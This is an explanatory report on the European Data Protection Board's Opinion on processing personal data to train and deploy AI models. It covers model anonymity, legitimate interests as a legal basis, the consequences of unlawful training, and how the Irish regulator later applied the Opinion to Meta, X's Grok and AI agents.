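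The DPC had asked about the difference between first-party and third-party data, and this led to an argument over consent. Some participants said that a company able to ask its own users for consent must do so. Barczentewicz replied that the GDPR does not rank consent above the other legal bases, and that it would be odd to require consent from a social network while allowing a company that scrapes the same posts to rely on legitimate interests. The comparison is fair, but one could equally conclude from it that the rules are too lenient on scrapers.

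He also wanted the Board to consider non-commercial as well as commercial interests on the controller's side. The Court of Justice had considered the public's freedom of information in *Google Spain*, its ruling on search engines, and he expected AI tools to become more important to Europeans than search engines were.

### Opinion or guidelines?

The day before the event, fifteen industry associations, including CCIA Europe, Allied for Startups and Technology Ireland, published a joint statement (eco, *Joint industry statement on the upcoming EDPB Opinion on data processing*). They welcomed the chance to comment but doubted that a "fast-track opinion" was right for such a complex subject, and suggested that more extensive guidelines might have been better. They also asked the Board to concentrate on the training of generative models, apply the same rules to every controller regardless of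 size, and avoid prescribing technical steps. Concentrating on the training of generative models would have made the Opinion considerably narrower than the Request.

The Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) already had complaints waiting and wanted a common answer soon. After the vote, its chairperson, Des Hogan, said the core questions were "EU-wide industry challenges" and needed a harmonised approach.

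The DPC had the better case on speed. In November 2024 Talus told the AI Office that the Board had started work on guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act interact. Thirteen months later, the EDPB's minutes show, members were still waiting for a first draft, which the lead rapporteur expected in the first half of 2026. Guidelines on training might have gone faster, but the Board would have had no deadline for finishing them. Meanwhile Meta's plan would have remained on hold, and authorities would have had to leave the complaints undecided or each decide them on its own.

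The associations' complaint about participation was stronger. Anyone can read draft guidelines and point out mistakes, but for this Opinion, selected participants answered questions about a text they had not seen, and the public first read it when it was final. *The EDPB's Rorschach Test* (2025), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that includes noyb, also criticised the expedited timeline and "limited and asymmetrical stakeholder involvement". Industry and the digital rights groups wanted opposite answers from the Board, which makes their agreement on this point more persuasive. Still, an opinion does not prevent the Board from issuing guidelines later.

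### The AI Office and the final text

The European Commission's AI Office oversees general-purpose AI models under the AI Act. Although the DPC had excluded that law from the Request, Talus invited the Office to a technical meeting on the Opinion on 21 November and to the Board's December plenary. The Office's head, Lucilla Sioli, attended the plenary, where Talus said that their cooperation had already begun in practice with the work on the Opinion, according to the minutes of the EDPB's *99th Plenary meeting* (2025). The public minutes do not include what the Office said about the draft.

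The members met online on 17 December to settle the remaining points. The discussion was confidential, but the minutes of the EDPB's *100th Plenary meeting* (2025) summarise the changes. The members welcomed the idea of opening the executive summary with a statement on the benefits of AI and the constructive role of the GDPR. They added text on when a developer may need to process data to avoid bias and errors, and a reference to the AI Act. The industry associations had asked for sufficient access to data, arguing partly that it reduces bias, but the minutes do not connect the addition to them.

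Two other passages took more discussion. The first was a list of factors for judging what people can reasonably expect to happen to their data. Some members thought it was long enough, and others wanted more practical examples. The second concerned a company that trains a model unlawfully and then uses it itself. The members amended both passages before approving them. They were still changing the second on the day of the vote, which suggests that it was among the harder parts to agree on.

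The Board then adopted the Opinion, with 26 EU members in favour, one against and one abstaining. A simple majority would have been enough. Iceland and Norway, which take part in the Board without a vote, also expressed support. The minutes do not identify the member that voted against or give its reasons.

### Legal effect

The Opinion does not bind companies. An authority that wants to fine a developer or stop its processing must still show that the developer breached the GDPR itself. Courts may also interpret the GDPR differently from the Board.

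Supervisory authorities must take utmost account of the Opinion. If an authority does not follow it, any other authority concerned or the European Commission can bring the matter to the Board under Article 65. The Board can then adopt, normally by a two-thirds majority, a decision that binds the authority. Guidelines have no equivalent mechanism, which is another argument for the DPC's choice to request an opinion.

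Neither a complainant such as noyb nor a company such as Meta can start that procedure. It also works best against an authority that contradicts a definite answer. On legitimate interests, the EDPB mostly gave authorities general considerations to apply to each case. An authority that applies them and reaches a result other authorities dislike can plausibly claim to have followed the Opinion.

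## The Board's answers and how they have been used

The Board left most cases to the authority handling them, but it ruled out several positions that regulators, companies and campaigners had held in 2024.

### Question 1: when a model is anonymous

The EDPB answered that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, so an authority must examine each model individually. The Board rejected the core of Hamburg's argument. It said that information from the training set may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, in a form unlike the original text, and still relate to a person if someone can extract it. This holds even if the information is inaccurate because the model inferred it statistically.

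A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood is insignificant that someone could obtain personal data about people in the training set, either by extracting it directly from the model or by querying the model, on purpose or by accident. For both routes, the authority applies the "reasonably likely" test from *Breyer* to the developer as well as to outsiders.

The two conditions require different protections. An output filter can stop a chatbot from displaying someone's address, but anyone who has downloaded the model can run it without the filter. The Board therefore treats such filters only as a way to reduce the risk from queries. Authorities may also accept less testing for a model that only a company's employees can use than for one that is publicly available.

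The likelihood must be insignificant "for any data subject". This appears to settle the argument at the November event about the journalist whom a model associated with crime, because a few such people are enough to prevent a model from being anonymous. The standard will probably be hard for a general-purpose chatbot to meet, since language models memorise facts about public figures, as even Barczentewicz accepted. A model that reads medical scans seems more likely to meet it.

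The developer must supply the evidence. According to the EDPB, it may include:

- how the developer chose its sources and removed unnecessary personal data;
- whether it used techniques such as differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to limit the influence of any one person's data;
- audits of the model's design;
- tests against known attacks, including the two kinds that the DPC had cited.

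Passing a test shows only that the model resists the attack tested. If a developer claims that its model is anonymous but its documentation does not convince the authority, the authority may find that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. The Board gave no figure for "insignificant", so two authorities could disagree about the same test results.

### Questions 2 and 3: the three-step test

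The EDPB confirmed that the GDPR does not rank consent above the other legal bases. A company may therefore rely on legitimate interests to train or use a model if it passes a three-step test. If it fails, it would need another legal basis. noyb's view that Meta had to ask for consent did not become a general rule.

The company's interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real rather than speculative. Developing a chatbot to assist users can qualify, as can detecting fraud. Privacy International had objected that general-purpose models make this difficult to assess. The Board partly answered this by saying that authorities should expect some detail even at an early stage, such as the type of model, its expected functions and whether the developer intends to sell it.

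**Necessity.** The processing must serve the interest, and there must be no less intrusive way reasonably available to achieve the purpose. A company fails this test if a model that involves no personal data would achieve the purpose. Authorities should also consider whether the amount of data is proportionate. The answer can depend on whether the company has a direct relationship with the people concerned, because that may give it less intrusive options.

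When the authority weighs the company's interest against people's rights, it considers the kind of data, the scale of the processing and its likely consequences. It gives heavy weight, for example, to financial data, location data and indiscriminate scraping. It also considers benefits, including those to the people themselves, such as better access to services.

#### What people can reasonably expect

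The balance depends partly on whether people could reasonably expect a company to use their data in this way. The EDPB listed factors including whether the data were public, whether people know their data are online, their relationship with the company and the website's privacy settings. A company cannot create the expectation just by mentioning training in its privacy policy.

The test in the GDPR's preamble is what people could expect when the company collected their data. This is a problem for a social network with a long archive, because someone who posted a holiday photo in 2010 could hardly have expected it to be used to train a chatbot. The Board did not say how far notifying users later can make up for that. It did note that the Court of Justice, in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, had doubted whether Meta's interest in improving its product could outweigh users' rights, given the scale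 of the processing and what users could expect.

For a model already in use, the Board distinguished between processing a user's inputs to tailor the service to that user and processing them to improve the service for everyone. It also asked authorities to assess the risks to users separately from the risks to people whose data was used in training.

#### Measures that can tip the balance

If people's rights seem to outweigh the company's interest, the company can add safeguards. The EDPB called these mitigating measures and said they do not include steps the GDPR already requires. This partly answers the complaint made at the November event that using less data belongs to the necessity test.

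One of the Board's examples is an unconditional opt-out before training. Under Article 21, a person who objects must normally give reasons relating to their own situation, and the company can refuse if it has compelling grounds. An opt-out without those limits goes further than the law requires. The Board treated it as an addition to the Article 21 right, so a company cannot offer it instead of that right.

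A company can also wait a reasonable time between collecting data and training on them, replace names with fake ones, or let people report that a model has reproduced their data. If it scrapes websites, it can respect a site's machine-readable objections and keep a list of people who do not want their data collected. The Board left it to authorities to decide how much weight to give each measure.

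### Question 4: three scenarios for unlawful training

An authority that finds a breach can fine the developer, restrict the processing or order the developer to erase the unlawfully processed data. The EDPB accepted that an authority may order the developer to delete the whole dataset, or even the model, if erasing only part of the dataset is impossible and the order is proportionate. The authority may consider whether the developer could retrain the model instead.

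The effect of the breach on later use depends on who uses the model and whether it still contains personal data. Suppose a fictional social network, Agora, trains a language model on its users' public posts without a valid legal basis.

In the first scenario, Agora runs a chatbot on the model, and people can still extract some of the posts. The authority must decide whether training the model and running the chatbot are separate activities with separate purposes, and how far the breach in training affects the running of the chatbot. If Agora relies on legitimate interests for the chatbot, the breach counts against it in the balancing test. If the authority orders Agora to delete the posts, Agora can no longer process them. The outcome may also depend on national law. The EDPB noted in a footnote that Italian law prohibits the use of data processed in breach of data protection rules.

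In the second scenario, Agora supplies the same model to a travel company for customer service. The travel company is responsible for its own processing and must make an appropriate check that Agora did not train the model unlawfully. The company should ask where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found a breach, and it should look more closely if its use poses greater risks. If a regulator has ruled against Agora, the travel company cannot claim ignorance. If nobody has, and the company checked carefully, its use may well be lawful. Hamburg had held only the developer responsible for the original violation, so the Board added a duty for business customers.

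In the third scenario, Agora makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it and can prove this to the authority. The GDPR then does not apply to the operation of the model itself, and the earlier breach should not affect that operation, whether Agora or the travel company uses the model. The breach also does not make it unlawful to process the personal data that customers later type into the chatbot.

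Agora remains liable for the training in all three scenarios. In the third, this creates some tension in the Board's answer, because the corrective measures it listed include deleting a model, which would affect later use. But deletion would be hard to justify as proportionate if nobody could obtain personal data from the model. Agora would then probably keep a product it built unlawfully, and a fine would be the main deterrent.

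### How much did the Opinion harmonise?

The day after the vote, the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) welcomed "a harmonised position for all Supervisory Authorities to take account of". Sunderland said the Opinion would help the DPC advise companies before they launched new models in Europe. In its annual report for 2025, the DPC (2026) again called the Opinion "harmonised Europe-wide".

Others stressed how much the Board had left open. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reported in *EDPB opinion sheds light on lawful AI training, DPA discretion* that the recommendations left decisions about lawful data use to the authorities' discretion. EDRi compared the Opinion to a Rorschach test in the title of its critique.

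The critics are mostly right that the Board left outcomes open, such as whether users expected training or whether an opt-out was good enough. The first scenario is especially open because the Board did not say when unlawful training makes the developer's own later use unlawful.

But the Opinion did remove some disagreements of principle. An authority that follows it can no longer treat every language model as anonymous, as Hamburg had, reject legitimate interests as a legal basis for AI training in every case, or accept a developer's claim of anonymity without evidence. In May 2025, the Data Protection Commission (DPC) described the result more modestly, saying the Board had provided "general criteria". That seems accurate, since the DPC obtained a common method and a few common rules, but much less certainty about how a given case would end.

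The lead authority system also produces some consistency, because other authorities can comment on the DPC's assessment of a company such as Meta before the company acts. For companies based in Ireland, consistency may depend as much on this cooperation as on the Opinion.

### Meta's training from May 2025

Meta reassessed the plan it had paused and sent the DPC new documents. After feedback from the other European authorities, the DPC made further recommendations, and Meta began training on 27 May 2025.

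The safeguards that the Data Protection Commission (DPC) listed closely match the Board's examples. Meta notified users in 2024 and 2025, gave them longer notice and made the objection form easier to use. The form was available for more than a year and worked inside the apps. Users could also keep public posts out of training by making them private. Meta updated its measures for de-identifying data and for filtering datasets and model outputs. It also revised its legitimate interests assessment, its impact assessment and its assessment of whether training was compatible with the data's original purpose. The Board had left the last two subjects out of the Opinion, but the DPC evidently still expected Meta to address them.

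The DPC said that Meta had been responsive and that it would continue to monitor the company, but it did not declare the training lawful. It also did not separate the safeguards the GDPR already requires from those that could count as mitigating measures, a distinction the Board had treated as important. The DPC required Meta to evaluate how well the safeguards were working and to report by October 2025.

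A German consumer association, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, went to court to stop the training. On 23 May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused to grant an injunction. It found that Meta could rely on legitimate interests and had no equally effective but less intrusive alternative. In weighing the interests, the court relied partly on the Opinion and on the measures Meta had taken in response. The proceedings were urgent and the court examined the case only summarily, so the judgment supports Meta less strongly than a ruling after a full trial would.

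### Grok and the new AI agents

The DPC opened its inquiry into the training of Grok in April 2025 and had not closed it as of its annual report for that year. If the DPC finds that the training was unlawful and that Grok's models contain personal data, other companies that build products on them would be in the Board's second scenario and would have to take the finding into account.

A different dispute arose in November 2026 over Grok Bot, X's AI agent, a program that can act for a user. X had trained models on material about other people that the agent had gathered. According to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026), which relayed a POLITICO report, the DPC called this a serious concern and asked X to stop, and X confirmed that it had suspended the practice. The headline of Gerke's *Irische Datenschützer stoppen Grok-Training* presented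 the regulator as having stopped the training, but by EconoTimes' account X agreed to a request, whereas in 2024 the DPC had to go to court.

The DPC made its own statement on 4 December 2026, without naming X or any other company. It had been in contact with several global technology companies about agents that users can connect to their email and direct messages. Some of these companies had planned to train models on data from private messages. The DPC (2026) said it had secured clear commitments that this "will not now happen".

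The main problem is that someone who writes to a friend probably doesn't know that the friend has given an agent access to the messages, let alone that a company might train a model on them. This person has no real chance to object, and it would be hard to argue under the Board's test that they expect the processing.

The DPC said that training on private communications "is not compliant with the GDPR", a firmer position than the Board had taken on public posts. The DPC was less categorical about sensitive data, such as health information, which it said companies may use for training only in full compliance with the law. Several companies promised not to use such data, but talks on this and other issues were continuing.

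### The DPC's record of supervision

Most of the DPC's work on AI takes place before a product launches and does not lead to a formal decision. The DPC's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, published in September 2026, describes a voluntary process in which the regulator tries to influence product design before any processing begins. One chapter covers the DPC's efforts to obtain guidance and a harmonised European approach, which was its stated aim in making the Request.

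Between 2021 and 2025 the DPC dealt with about 180 AI products and services from companies including Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X, according to its *Data Protection Commission publishes AI Insights Report* (2026). Most of these contacts ended in recommendations. Deputy commissioner Cathal Ryan told a conference that AI accounted for a quarter of the DPC's contacts with companies and other controllers, and that 79% of that AI work concerned generative AI, according to Linkomies' *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*.

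The DPC identified two critical areas, transparency and the reliance on legitimate interests for training. Transparency came up in 72% of the supervision team's decisions, according to *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* (Woollacott, 2026). Companies sometimes had an understandable reason for saying little, for example that criminals could evade a fraud detector if they knew how it worked. The DPC answered that information given afterwards cannot replace what people must be told before processing starts.

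These figures show that the DPC is busy, but not how it applies the Opinion. When the DPC makes recommendations in private, outsiders cannot easily compare them with the Board's criteria or with another authority's decisions. For example, the DPC did not give the results of Meta's evaluation in its announcement of the report or in its December statement.

### New guidelines and a proposal to change the law

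In July 2026 the Board adopted draft guidelines on two subjects that the DPC had hoped the Opinion would help with. The draft on anonymisation (02/2026) is relevant to question 1. The Opinion told authorities to use the Board's most recent guidance on anonymisation, which was then a 2014 text that predates large language models. Once final, the new guidelines will replace the 2014 text in that role.

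The second draft, the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), gives more detail on third-party data, which the DPC had asked about in question 2. It covers private organisations that scrape websites to train generative AI or pay others to do so. Under the draft, they may not have to inform each person if that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. They should still set precise collection criteria, consider synthetic data before collecting real data, and date the material and check its accuracy before training.

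The EDPB also says companies could comply with the duty to minimise data by avoiding websites that clearly oppose scraping. In the Opinion, it had offered this mainly as a possible mitigating measure. The change could make the balancing test harder for scrapers to pass, because a step the law requires in a particular case does not also count as mitigation. The draft still leaves room for judgment, since it presents these steps as measures a company could take and keeps the same three-step test.

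In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to state expressly that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. The proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. It would keep the balancing test and give people an unconditional right to object, which the Board had treated only as an optional safeguard.

The proposal also includes an exception for sensitive data that remain in a training set despite a developer's efforts to keep them out. This addresses the Article 9 problem that the DPC had left out of the Request. The exception would help a company that trains on public posts far more than another opinion on legitimate interests could, because the Board can only interpret the prohibition in Article 9. Adding an exception requires the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments.
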